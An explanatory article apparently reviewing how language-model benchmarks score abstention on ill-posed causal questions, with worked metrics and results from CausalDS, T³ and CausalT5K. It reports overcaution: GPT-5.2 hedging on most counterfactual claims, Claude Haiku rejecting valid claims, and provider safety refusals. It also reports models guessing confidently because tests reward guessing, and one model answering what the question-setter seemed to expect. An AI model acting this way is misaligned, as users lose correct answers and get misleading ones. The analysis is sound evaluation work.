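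If "salary" is just another word for "income", the objection is correct, which can be proved with two models. In both, everyone with a high income is highly educated. In the first model, people with a low income have a low job title exactly when they are poorly educated. People with a high income would therefore not have had a low job title if their income had been low, and the effect is 0.3018 − 0 = 0.3018. In the second model, people with a low income have a low job title exactly when they are highly educated. The question does not exclude this odd rule, which makes the effect 0.3018 − 1 = −0.6982. Both models can match the two published probabilities, so those probabilities do not even determine whether the effect is positive or negative.

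#### The other four verdicts

One question in CLadder asks whether an event called uvzi is more likely than not. Its probability is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.412, so the correct answer is "No", but the official answer is "Yes".

Another CLadder question is whether a captain "negatively" affects a prisoner. The captain's execution order raises the prisoner's probability of death from 30 to 69 per cent. The question is ambiguous, as Dai and colleagues say, because the effect on that probability is positive but the effect is bad for the prisoner.

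One CaLM question is about the direct effect of humidity on rainfall with "the mediator" held constant. The graph contains no mediator, which Dai and colleagues regard as an ambiguity. The wording is faulty, but because nothing lies between humidity and rainfall in the graph, the direct effect equals the total effect, 0.0469 − 0.3139 = −0.267. The official answer, that high humidity would not make rain more likely, follows from the stated numbers.

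For the CounterBench question about Lumbo, Dai and colleagues point out that "causes" need not mean "always produces". This criticism is fair, because the official answer, "Yes", assumes that it does. They also find it unclear whether Trune was observed in the actual world or in the world without Ziklo. If the rules are deterministic, the answer is the same either way. If Trune was observed in the actual world, Blaf must have occurred, and Blaf would have caused Trune even without Ziklo. If Trune was observed in the world without Ziklo, Vork and Lumbo follow directly.

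#### Proof of unanswerability

The jyka question looked unanswerable because a number seemed to be missing. To label a query non-identifiable, an evaluator should produce two models that fit everything in the question but give different answers, as with the CaLM question. To label a query undefined because of its evidence, the evaluator should show that no possible combination of values fits that evidence. The answerable twin also needs a calculation that uses only the information in the text.

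Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that their labels don't prove a question is unanswerable. They count a question as unanswerable if they have deleted the only example containing a word that appears in the question or its answer. In one puzzle, for instance, a single example contains the Pali word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it. By this measure, deleting one example can make at least one question unanswerable in 46 of their 53 puzzles. But a solver may be able to infer a missing word from related forms in the other examples, and language models often answered correctly after the deletion. Some of those answers may come from memory of the published puzzles, while others may mean that the question was still answerable.

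TreeCut, a set of artificial arithmetic problems that Majmudar and Filatova describe for comparison, avoids uncertainty about whether a question really has no answer. Its generator builds each problem from a tree of quantities in which a single path of calculations leads to the answer. Removing a link on that path makes the problem provably unsolvable, because the tree contains no other path to the answer.

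## Scoring abstention separately from accuracy

Suppose two language models take a test of 100 matched pairs, so each gets 100 answerable questions and 100 ill-posed ones. On an answerable question, a model can be right, be wrong or abstain. On an ill-posed question it can only abstain or answer, and any answer is a mistake. The results are:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 88 | 50 |
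| Answerable: wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Answerable: abstained | 2 | 40 |
| Ill-posed: abstained | 22 | 60 |
| Ill-posed: answered | 78 | 40 |

If we add up correct answers and justified abstentions, A gets 88 + 22 = 110 out of 200 and B gets 50 + 60 = 110, so both score 55 per cent. But A answers most of the questions that have no answer, while B declines to answer 40 questions that do have one.

### The basic rates

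Five measures describe the two models better than the pooled score:

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate on ill-posed queries | abstentions on ill-posed questions / all ill-posed questions | 22% | 60% |
| False abstention rate | abstentions on answerable questions / all answerable questions | 2% | 40% |
| Accuracy among answered items | correct answers / answerable questions the model answered | 90% | 83% |
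| Abstention precision | abstentions on ill-posed questions / all abstentions | 92% | 60% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of the first rate and precision | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The first measure is also called abstention recall. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) calculates recall, precision and F1, but focuses on recall because the models tested generally had high precision. Recall needs to be paired with a second measure, because a model that always abstains has a recall of 100 per cent.

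F1 balances recall against precision badly when half of the questions are ill-posed. A model that abstains on all 200 questions is useless, but it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives it an F1 of 0.67, higher than that of A or B.

Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If the test had 900 answerable questions and 100 ill-posed ones, and B abstained at the same rates, it would abstain correctly 60 times and wrongly 360 times. Its precision would fall from 60 to 14 per cent. The first two rates don't depend on the mix, because each is calculated from only one kind of question.

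### Separating recognition from caution

Model B abstains on more ill-posed questions than model A. It could be better at recognising them, or it could just abstain more readily on all questions. Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish between these explanations.

The theory assumes that each question produces some level of suspicion in the model, and that the model abstains when this level passes a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for answerable questions and another of the same width for ill-posed questions, centred higher if the model can tell the two kinds apart at all. The sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The position of the threshold reflects how willing the model is to abstain. Lowering the threshold raises the abstention rate for both kinds of question but leaves d′ unchanged.

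To calculate d′, let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Then

d′ = z(abstention rate on ill-posed queries) − z(false abstention rate)

For the two models this gives:

- Model A: z(0.22) − z(0.02) = −0.77 + 2.05 = 1.28
- Model B: z(0.60) − z(0.40) = 0.25 + 0.25 ≈ 0.51

A model that abstains equally often on both kinds of question has a d′ of 0. By this measure, A is much better than B at distinguishing ill-posed questions from answerable ones, and it rarely abstains because its threshold is high. If we lowered A's threshold until it abstained on 40 per cent of answerable questions, as B does, it should abstain on about 85 per cent of ill-posed ones, compared with B's 60 per cent.

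This conclusion depends on the bell curves. Both models have a gap of 20 percentage points between their two abstention rates. A scores higher only because going from 2 to 22 per cent covers more distance along a bell curve than going from 40 to 60 per cent.

A different assumption reverses the ranking. Suppose a model recognises a share r of ill-posed questions with certainty and abstains at random, at a fixed rate, on all other questions, both ill-posed and well-posed. That fixed rate is then its false abstention rate. For A, r + (1 − r) × 0.02 = 0.22, so r is about 20 per cent. For B, r + (1 − r) × 0.40 = 0.60, so r is about 33 per cent.

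Testing A at one level of caution can't show which assumption is right. But an evaluator could instruct A to be more cautious until it abstains on 40 per cent of answerable questions. It would then abstain on 85 per cent of ill-posed questions if the bell-curve assumption is right, and on 52 per cent if the alternative is.

### Risk and coverage

If a model gives a confidence level with each answer, an evaluator can test every abstention threshold without running the model again. Evaluators usually plot the results as a risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of questions answered and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

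Suppose a model answers ten questions, and we sort its answers from most to least confident. The seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong. If we keep only the first six, coverage is 60 per cent and risk is zero. Keeping seven gives a risk of 1/7, or 14 per cent, and keeping all ten gives 30 per cent. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the risk would be about 30 per cent at every level of coverage.

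On a test where half of the questions are ill-posed, a model that answers everything has a risk of at least 50 per cent. An ideal model's risk would stay at zero up to a coverage of 50 per cent and then rise. We have only one point on the risk-coverage curve for each of our two models. A answers 176 of the 200 questions and gets 88 wrong, so its coverage is 88 per cent and its risk is 50 per cent. B answers 100 and gets 50 wrong, so its coverage is 50 per cent and its risk is also 50 per cent.

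The curve counts an arithmetic error and a number given for an undefined query as the same kind of error, so a second curve is worth plotting, with the false abstention rate on one axis and the abstention rate on ill-posed queries on the other. It also provides the data needed to choose between the two assumptions about A and B.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with only a 10 per cent chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model maximises its expected score by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models keep stating falsehoods confidently partly because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing.

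Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and score replies as follows:

- a correct answer gets 1
- an abstention gets 0
- a wrong answer gets −t/(1 − t)

If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model scores best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold, t. A wrong answer loses 1 point if t is 0.5, 3 points if t is 0.75 and 9 points if t is 0.9. If t is 0, the score is ordinary accuracy.

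*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works through the case where t is 0.5, which developers have used as a reward in training. It also describes a variant that keeps the score at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and gives 2t − 1 for abstaining. This is the same rule on a different scale, since answering still has the higher expected score only when p is greater than t.

Across the whole test, A gives 88 right answers and 88 wrong ones, and B gives 50 of each. At t = 0.5, both score 0. At t = 0.2, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, so A scores 66 and B scores 37.5. At t = 0.75, A scores −176 and B scores −100, both lower than the 0 a model would get by never answering.

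#### Why the rule does not test recognition

The penalty rule is a useful test of whether a model can estimate how likely it is to be right, but it doesn't test whether the model recognises that a question has no answer. It gives 0 to both "I don't know" and "undefined, because the lamp is always lit when the switch is on". A model could score 0 on the lamp question because it found the contradiction or because it had low confidence in its arithmetic.

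All 656 training questions in Pan and colleagues' study have known answers, so a model that learns to abstain on some of them is learning the limits of its own knowledge. Pan and colleagues also adjust the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed, with the largest bonus when every attempt fails. A question that is too hard for the model would therefore get the same bonus as one that has no answer.

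One way to fix this is to count "undefined" as an answer that scores 1 on an undefined query and −t/(1 − t) on an answerable one, while "I don't know" scores 0 on both. If t is 0.5 and there are equal numbers of each kind of query, a model that always replies "undefined" scores 0 overall and would have to tell the two kinds apart to do better.

### How published tests score abstention

#### Two accuracies

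The simplest published scheme reports accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions separately. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for general questions, such as fact-checks and common misconceptions, and also reports overall accuracy. Of our two models, A would score 88 per cent on answerable questions and 22 per cent on unanswerable ones, and B would score 50 and 60 per cent.

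Abstention needs its own score because overall accuracy depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. In TruthfulQA, one of their datasets, that share is only 10.3 per cent. GPT-4.1 got 88.0 per cent of the answerable questions right and abstained on 47.6 per cent of the unanswerable ones, for an overall accuracy of 83.8 per cent. With equal numbers of each, the same two rates would give only 67.8 per cent. The tie between A and B also depends on the mix of questions. If a tenth of the questions were ill-posed, A would score 81 per cent and B 51. If nine tenths were, A would score 29 per cent and B 59.

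Accuracy on answerable questions still doesn't separate mistakes from abstentions. B scores 50 per cent by abstaining on 40 questions and getting 10 wrong, but a model that never abstained and got 50 wrong would score the same. The false abstention rate distinguishes them, since it is 40 per cent for B and zero for the other model.

#### Utility, Safety and Wise Refusal

Chang uses a three-way split for the benchmark CausalT3, or T3, whose causal claims are valid, invalid or underdetermined:

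- Utility is the share of valid claims that the model accepts.
- Safety is the share of invalid claims that it rejects.
- Wise Refusal is the share of underdetermined claims on which it abstains.

In one underdetermined case, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. The text doesn't say whether anything else could have turned it on, so nobody can tell whether the light would have stayed off without her.

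Scoring Utility and Safety separately exposes models that reject nearly every causal claim. Such a model makes few false causal claims, and it would have high overall accuracy on a test made up mostly of invalid claims.

A weakness of Safety, though, is that abstaining on an invalid claim lowers it exactly as much as endorsing the claim does. A model that endorsed 80 of 100 invalid claims and a model that abstained on 80 would both have a Safety of 20 per cent if they rejected the rest. Chang gives conflicting explanations for GPT-5.2's Safety of 20 per cent on counterfactual claims. The text attributes the low score to withholding judgement, while a table lists it as an example of accepting invalid claims.

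Chang also reports how often models abstain across all the counterfactual claims, but this rate combines justified and unjustified abstentions. A three-by-three table, with rows for the correct labels and columns for the model's labels, would avoid both problems.

#### Pass or fail when either side abstains

CausalDS, the data-analysis benchmark with non-identifiable effects, has to combine abstentions and numerical estimates in its scoring. It normally scores an estimate by its distance from the true effect, but an abstention has no distance to measure, and the distance is irrelevant if the effect is non-identifiable. Leban and colleagues therefore score a task as pass or fail if the answer key lists abstention as correct or the model abstains. The model passes if both conditions hold and fails if only one does.

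This rule scores a model on every non-identifiable task and on any answerable task where that model abstained, so the set of tasks depends on the model. For our two models, the rule would score A on 102 tasks, of which it passes 22 (22 per cent), and B on 140, of which it passes 60 (43 per cent).

The rule also changes what "false abstention" means. B abstained on 40 of 100 answerable questions, but its false abstention figure is 29 per cent because the 40 are counted as a share of a group of 140. On the harder of the benchmark's two exams, GPT-5.5 has a "false abstention" figure of 16.8 per cent, which is about 11 or 12 tasks, or roughly 8 per cent of the 144 that had an answer.

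Because the group of tasks being scored varies, Leban and colleagues also report results on a fixed set, chosen from the answer key alone. Numerical scores have the same problem, since a model that abstains on the hardest estimates leaves them out of its average error. Readers therefore need to see how many estimates it gave.

#### Abstaining when the answer would have been wrong

*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called Abstain Accuracy, which counts an abstention as correct if the model would otherwise have given a wrong answer. Suppose B would have got 30 of the 40 answerable questions it abstained on wrong. Those 30 abstentions would count as correct, and B's score would rise from 55 to (50 + 30 + 60) / 200 = 70 per cent.

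This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model knows its own limits, and six of the nine datasets contain only answerable questions. But it is too generous for ill-posed queries. A model that calls the ordinary lamp question "undefined" has misjudged the question, even if it would also have got the arithmetic wrong. "I don't know" would have been an honest reply there, so a scorer should record which of the two replies the model gave.

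### Checking the stated reason

An abstention can be correct by luck. Suppose 20 of A's 22 abstentions on ill-posed questions identify the actual fault, but only 15 of B's 60 do. Then the abstentions show that A recognised 20 of the 100 ill-posed questions and B only 15, although B abstained almost three times as often.

CausalDS accepts "null", "unknown", "n/a" or an empty field as an abstention, without checking the model's reason for abstaining. This makes scoring fast and consistent, but a model that leaves a field blank because it got stuck gets the same credit as one that proved the effect non-identifiable.

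For questions with impossible evidence, a program can check the model's reason if the model has to list the conflicting facts. The program checks whether those facts can occur together in the causal model behind the question. It should then remove each fact in turn and confirm that the rest become possible, because otherwise a model could pass by listing every given fact. In the lamp question with a flat battery, "the switch was on and the lamp was off" passes, but "the battery was flat and the lamp was off" fails because those two facts can occur together.

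A program can similarly check a repair, in which the language model proposes one changed observation that would make the question answerable and gives the new answer. The program calculates whether that answer is right. For non-identifiable queries, the language model could supply two causal models that fit the information but give different answers.

Checking whether a reply is consistent with itself is easier, but it shows less. Chang uses a judge model to check whether a reply's conclusion follows from its reasoning, without showing the judge the correct labels. The judge can catch a reply that finds a fatal flaw in a claim and then endorses the claim anyway. Chang points out that a model that reasons incorrectly but consistently will pass.

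### Errors by judge models

When replies are in ordinary prose, someone has to decide which of them count as abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues give this job to a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which labels each reply "yes" or "no". It agreed with human labels on 88 per cent of a sample of replies. (Pan and colleagues, who use the same judge, give the figure as 82.3 per cent.)

An error rate of 12 per cent can distort a comparison badly. Suppose the judge mislabels 12 per cent of abstentions as answers and 12 per cent of answers as abstentions. A really abstains on 2 per cent of answerable questions, but the judge would report 0.02 × 0.88 + 0.98 × 0.12, or 13.5 per cent. The effect on all four rates is:

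| | Model A, true | Model A, as judged | Model B, true | Model B, as judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate on ill-posed queries | 22% | 28.7% | 60% | 57.6% |
| False abstention rate | 2% | 13.5% | 40% | 42.4% |
| d′ | 1.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Most of A's advantage in d′ disappears. Judge errors lower A's d′ more because A rarely abstains on answerable questions, so most of the false abstentions recorded for it are the judge's mistakes.

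If we know the judge's error rates, we can reverse the calculation. For A's ill-posed questions, (0.287 − 0.12) / (0.88 − 0.12) = 0.22. But this requires separate error rates for abstentions and answers, which we can't get from an overall accuracy of 88 per cent. The rates may also differ between the models under test. If the judge tends to mistake cautious wording for abstention, it will overstate the abstention rate of any model that hedges its answers. Human checkers should therefore label a sample of each model's replies to both kinds of question.

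The best replies to ill-posed questions are among the hardest to label. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, to include replies that express uncertainty or answer only part of a question. A reply that explains why the lamp question is undefined and then adds "if someone misread the lamp, the probability is 0.2" abstains and then answers a different question, but a judge that looks for a number might mark it as an answer. The reply "0.2, though real lamps can be unpredictable" is an answer with a caveat, but a judge that looks for caveats might mark it as an abstention. A separate status field avoids most of these ambiguities.

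### Confidence intervals for matched pairs

The two questions in a matched pair share almost all of their text, so a model's replies to them are not independent. A confusing story, for example, may lead a model to abstain on both versions. An evaluator should therefore record results pair by pair as well as in total.

B's totals show how much this can matter. B abstains on 60 ill-posed questions and 40 answerable ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. The uncertainty in that difference depends on the pairs in which B abstained on one question but not the other. Let b be the number of pairs in which it abstained only on the ill-posed question, c the number in which it abstained only on the answerable one, and n the number of pairs. The standard error of the difference is approximately

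√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If B's 40 false abstentions all came in pairs where it also abstained on the ill-posed question, then b is 20 and c is 0. The standard error is 4 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 28. If none came in such pairs, b is 60 and c is 40, and the interval runs from about 1 to 39, even though the totals are the same.

Pairs also allow a stricter score, the share of pairs in which the model answers one question correctly and abstains on the other. A model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. This score too must be computed from the individual pairs, because A's totals are consistent with any score from 10 to 22 per cent and B's with any from 10 to 50 per cent.

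Estimates of sensitivity are especially uncertain when false abstentions are rare. If A had abstained on one answerable question instead of two, its d′ would have been 1.55 instead of 1.28. With none it would have been infinite, which is why analysts usually add a small correction to the counts. If all the questions are independent, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 0.7 to 1.9 for A and 0.2 to 0.9 for B. These intervals overlap, so a hundred pairs are barely enough to separate the two models, even though they behave very differently.

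To allow for the pairing, an evaluator can use the bootstrap. This means drawing 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recalculating d′ for both language models, and doing this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. If several pairs come from the same causal model, the evaluator should draw causal models instead of pairs, because a language model that misunderstands a causal model is likely to fail on all of its questions. Running the same questions again is no substitute for new ones, because it measures only how consistent a language model is on the questions it happened to get. For this reason, Leban and colleagues resampled the tasks as well as running each exam three times.

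A confidence interval for Safety must also be based on the number of invalid claims, since Safety concerns only those. Chang gives GPT-5.2's Safety of 20 per cent an interval from 12.7 to 29.2 per cent, which is the interval for 20 successes out of 100. But 100 is the number of all counterfactual claims in the benchmark. If 40 of them were invalid, the interval would run from about 9 to 36 per cent.

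## What tests of causal questions have found

The ill-posed causal questions in published tests of language models are mostly of two kinds. Some ask for effects that the available data cannot determine, and others ask for judgements about short stories that leave out a deciding fact. Results vary widely between models, and also between questions that are unanswerable for much the same reason.

### Effects that the data cannot determine

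CausalDS, the data-analysis benchmark, has the most detailed results. Each task consists of a short story about what affects what, a question and often a table of data. The language model works as an agent that can run commands and write programs before saving its answer to a file. Leban and colleagues tested twelve models on two exams. The "realistic" exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based partly on published causal research. The "hard" exam has 200 tasks, most with very noisy data. Each model took both exams three times.

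Abstention was the correct response to 16 of the realistic tasks and 56 of the hard ones, because the effect in question was non-identifiable. The table shows how often each model abstained on those tasks, and how often it abstained on the 144 hard tasks that had an answer. (The figures follow from averages in the paper, which uses a different denominator.)

| Model | Abstention rate on ill-posed queries, realistic exam | Abstention rate on ill-posed queries, hard exam | False abstention rate, hard exam |
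|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 100% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50% | 90% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 87% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 85% | under 1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56% | 80% | 3% |
| K2-MoVA 36B | 54% | 76% | 8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 46% | 76% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 65% | 6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 44% | 58% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 51% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 50% | 1% |
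| Gemma 4 26B | 31% | 44% | 10% |

On the realistic exam, the typical model abstained on only about half of the questions that had no answer. Eight of the twelve models got at least 96 per cent of the answerable questions right when the answer was short, such as the direction of an effect. Claude Opus 4.8 got all of these right but answered 40 per cent of the questions that had no answer.

GPT-6 Astra is the exception. It missed two of its 48 chances to abstain on the realistic exam and none on the hard one, and in three runs of the hard exam it abstained wrongly only once. So current models can tell when to abstain, though most do so unreliably.

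GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 abstained on similar shares of the ill-posed hard tasks, 87 and 85 per cent. But GPT-5.5 also abstained on about 11 answerable tasks per run, while Fable averaged less than one, so Fable was much better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. Fable's lower figure on the realistic exam may be partly due to safety refusals by its provider, which some of the stories triggered, because missing answers count as failures. Leban and colleagues removed such stories from the hard exam in advance.

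The realistic exam has only 16 ill-posed tasks, too few to rank models with similar abstention rates. A model that abstains on 8 of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 72 per cent.

#### Asking for an estimate or asking whether one exists

Some models recognised that an effect was non-identifiable when asked about identifiability, but gave a number when asked for an estimate. On the realistic exam, Claude Opus 4.8 abstained in 13 of 15 attempts at identification questions, such as whether the data can determine an effect or which method would do so. When asked to estimate a non-identifiable effect, it abstained in 1 of 9 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar gap on the hard exam, with success rates of 79 per cent on identification questions and 36 per cent on estimation questions.

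The two sets of questions did not use the same stories, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, a good score on "Is this identifiable?" is weak evidence that a model will object when a user simply asks for the effect.

The hardest family of questions was the one Leban and colleagues call bias diagnostics. In the relevant version, the model either lists the variables that an analyst must not control for when estimating an effect or replies with a code for "not identifiable". The average success rate at abstaining was 31 per cent on the realistic exam and 51 per cent on the hard one, though these averages are based on only three and six tasks respectively. The models often failed to abstain even though the instructions named "not identifiable" as a possible reply.

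Models were better at abstaining on counterfactual questions, which asked for the average effect of a treatment on those who actually received it, than on questions about effects on the whole population. On the realistic exam, the average success rate at abstaining was 75 per cent for counterfactual questions and 50 per cent for population questions. On the hard exam, the rates were 72 and 63 per cent.

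#### The irrigation subsidy

One bias-diagnostic task shows how models overclaim. In it, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation, and a farm irrigates only if the subsidy is large enough and its soil is permeable. Irrigation increases erosion. Permeability also affects erosion, but nobody has measured it.

The subsidy is an instrument, a variable that influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. Comparing farms with high and low subsidies can show what irrigation does on farms that irrigate because of the subsidy, but not what it would do on farms with impermeable soil, which never irrigate.

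Suppose that half of the farms have permeable soil, and that irrigation raises erosion there by 2 tons per hectare. If u is the unknown effect on the other half, the average effect is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × u = 1 + 0.5u

The data contain no information about u, so the average effect is non-identifiable. The correct reply to the task was the code for that.

Seven of the twelve models gave the same wrong reply in all three runs, that the effect was identifiable by some route other than controlling for variables. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. The models' written reasoning shows that they went wrong in different ways:

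- Kimi K2.6 worked out that an instrument may not reveal the average effect, then guessed that whoever set the question expected the simpler answer.
- Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the effects were linear and additive, which would make u equal to 2 as well. The story doesn't say so.
- Qwen 3.6 35B confirmed that the subsidy met the standard conditions for an instrument and stopped there, without asking which farms the result would apply to.

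Kimi K2.6 found the problem but failed when deciding what to report, while Qwen did not find it. A single score counts both failures as the same error.

#### Which structures cause which errors

Across both exams and all runs, Leban and colleagues counted 796 unjustified answers, in which a model treated a non-identifiable effect as identifiable. Most of these (502) came from stories built around an instrument, and another 243 from larger stories that contained something resembling one.

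The models did much better on stories built around negative controls, which are variables that analysts use to detect hidden common causes. The effects in these stories were also non-identifiable, but the average success rate was 92 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for stories built around instruments on the same exam. This helps explain why most models abstained more often on the hard exam than on the realistic one, which had 27 stories built around an instrument and only one built around negative controls.

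Models abstained on answerable tasks 261 times, about 3 per cent of their attempts at those tasks, but gave unjustified answers 796 times, about 31 per cent of their attempts at unanswerable ones. Many of the false abstentions involved a "front-door" structure, in which a hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome but the treatment works entirely through something measurable. For example, a drug might affect recovery only by changing the level of a hormone. If nothing hidden confounds the hormone's links with the drug and with recovery, an analyst can identify the drug's effect despite the hidden factor by estimating each link and combining the estimates.

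GLM 5.3, GPT-5.5 and K2-MoVA abstained in all three runs on one such task. The models typically noticed the hidden common cause and concluded that the question couldn't be answered. Models may make both errors because they rely on familiar features of a problem, such as an instrument or a hidden cause, instead of checking whether the data determine the answer. The exams can't confirm this because their stories differ in several ways at once.

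#### Changes between runs

The decisions were often unstable. Each exam had a fixed set of tasks that a model could only pass or fail, 34 on the realistic exam and 97 on the hard one. Leban and colleagues report how many of these each model passed in at least one run and in all three. The difference between the two is the share on which its result changed:

| Model | Result changed, realistic exam | Result changed, hard exam |
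|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 18% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38% | 43% |
| Average of all twelve models | 22% | 20% |

A single run is a poor guide to what a model will do with a particular question. Among tasks on which a model made a reasoning error at least once, it made one in all three runs only 36 per cent of the time. These tasks include answerable questions, so the figures do not only reflect changes in whether a model abstained.

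A follow-up with ten attempts at each of 45 tasks found the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra's results barely depended on the number of attempts. GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B came close to Astra if one success in five attempts was enough, but fell far behind if all five had to succeed. The stricter measure matters more because a user normally asks once.

### Judging identifiability directly

The UniCo question set by Dai and colleagues includes questions about whether a causal query is identifiable. GPT-5.4-mini answered 36 per cent of these correctly. Qwen3-8B answered 47.4 per cent correctly, rising to 79.8 per cent after fine-tuning (further training).

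The improvement shows that a small model can learn to make many of these judgements, but accuracy alone doesn't show which judgements improved. If half of the questions were identifiable, a model could score 79.8 per cent by getting about 80 per cent of each kind right, or by getting every identifiable question right and only 59.6 per cent of the others.

Leban and colleagues point out that UniCo's numerical questions are all built to be solvable. A model therefore sees non-identifiable queries only when the question is about identifiability. Given how Claude Opus 4.8 behaved on CausalDS, the fine-tuned Qwen might still answer a non-identifiable query with a number when asked for one.

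### Stories that leave out a deciding fact

*T³* (Chang, 2026) tests causal judgement with 454 short stories, each followed by a claim. In 100 of them the claim is counterfactual, and the model can label it VALID, INVALID or CONDITIONAL, where CONDITIONAL means that the story doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The CONDITIONAL cases are non-identifiable queries in everyday language, without equations or probabilities.

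GPT-5.2 chose CONDITIONAL for 92 per cent of the counterfactual claims. It rejected only 20 per cent of invalid claims, a measure called Safety, while the older GPT-4-Turbo rejected 75 per cent. Chang describes the newer model's behaviour as "paralysis" and concludes that it hedges when it should decide.

The gap in Safety is too large to be due to chance. Even if only 20 of the 100 claims were invalid, GPT-5.2 would have rejected 4 of them and GPT-4-Turbo 15. But Safety is calculated only from invalid claims, so it doesn't measure how either model handled claims that the stories left open. Chang describes the gap as one on "ambiguous counterfactuals", but the definition of Safety doesn't support that description.

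#### How many of the abstentions were wrong?

Chang doesn't report how many of the 100 claims had CONDITIONAL as the correct label, but the other figures put some limits on it.

If GPT-5.2 labelled 92 of the 100 claims CONDITIONAL, it gave a definite verdict on only 8, so it rejected at most 8 invalid claims. Since it rejected a fifth of the invalid claims, at most 40 claims were invalid, and at least 60 were valid or underdetermined.

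In a separate table, GPT-5.2's overall accuracy on the counterfactual claims is 59.5 per cent. Definite verdicts can account for at most 8 percentage points of that, so correct uses of CONDITIONAL must account for at least 51.5. On these figures, more than half of its abstentions were right.

At least 32.5 per cent of all its answers (92 − 59.5) would then be wrong abstentions, but the same table puts excessive hedging at only 15 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile if they describe a single run. They may come from different sets of instructions, since one of Chang's protocols for counterfactuals allows only the answers VALID and INVALID. Either way, the 92 per cent is not a false abstention rate.

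#### Two buttons, two labels

Some of the labels are debatable. The story in which Alice presses a button and a light turns on is labelled CONDITIONAL, because something else might have turned on the light.

In another story, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. The claim is that the machine would not have beeped if Bob had not pressed the button. GPT-5.2 answered CONDITIONAL because the machine might have a timer or a second trigger. Chang cites this reply as a failure and praises GPT-4-Turbo for answering VALID, since people would normally take the button to be the cause.

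Nothing in the wording explains why the causal question is open for Alice's button but settled for Bob's. A model that gave both the same label would get one wrong. Chang acknowledges that causal ambiguity in ordinary language is subjective, and that results on ambiguous cases partly measure agreement with the annotation guidelines.

Labels derived from a full causal model avoid this problem. If the text said that nothing except the button could make the machine beep, VALID would be correct. If it said that a timer might also have caused the beep, but didn't say whether the timer was set, CONDITIONAL would be correct. Without either statement, the test mostly measures how literally a model reads the text.

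### Rejecting claims that are true

A model can also look cautious because it rejects too many claims. On CausalT5K, a benchmark of 5,147 cases by Geng and colleagues, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96 per cent of invalid causal claims (its Safety score) but accepted only 40 per cent of valid ones (its Utility score). Its overall accuracy of 68 per cent does not show this imbalance.

This pilot result covers claims based on observed associations and comes from the smaller T³ set, not all 5,147 cases. The percentages are consistent with Haiku accepting 20 of 50 valid claims and rejecting 48 of 50 invalid ones, but a table in *T³* lists only 50 association cases altogether, so the exact sample is unclear. With 50 valid claims, the 95 per cent interval for the Utility figure is about 28 to 54 per cent.

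| Model | Utility | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 96% |

In one story, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat and the sulphur ignites. Haiku answered that striking the match didn't cause it to light, because oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary. Those conditions were necessary, but that doesn't make the causal claim false.

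Haiku answered wrongly rather than abstaining. The claim about the match is well-posed, as are the other valid and invalid claims behind these figures, so the result is not evidence of whether models recognise ill-posed questions.

#### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Geng and colleagues also report a pilot with 1,000 cases about interventions, which tested whether models that detected a flaw in the causal reasoning then corrected their final answer. The five models detected 77 to 91 per cent of the flaws, but did not correct their final answer in about half of those cases.

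Llama 3.3 70B had a detection rate of 91.2 per cent and an uncorrected rate of 49.5 per cent. If the uncorrected rate is a share of the flaws noticed, as the paper defines it, Llama noticed and corrected 46 per cent of all the flaws (0.912 × 0.505), the highest figure of the five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed 87 per cent but corrected only 39 per cent. The paper singles out Llama as the worst at turning detection into correction because it has the widest "gap", 41.7 percentage points, but a wide gap is a good result because the gap is the detection rate minus the uncorrected rate.

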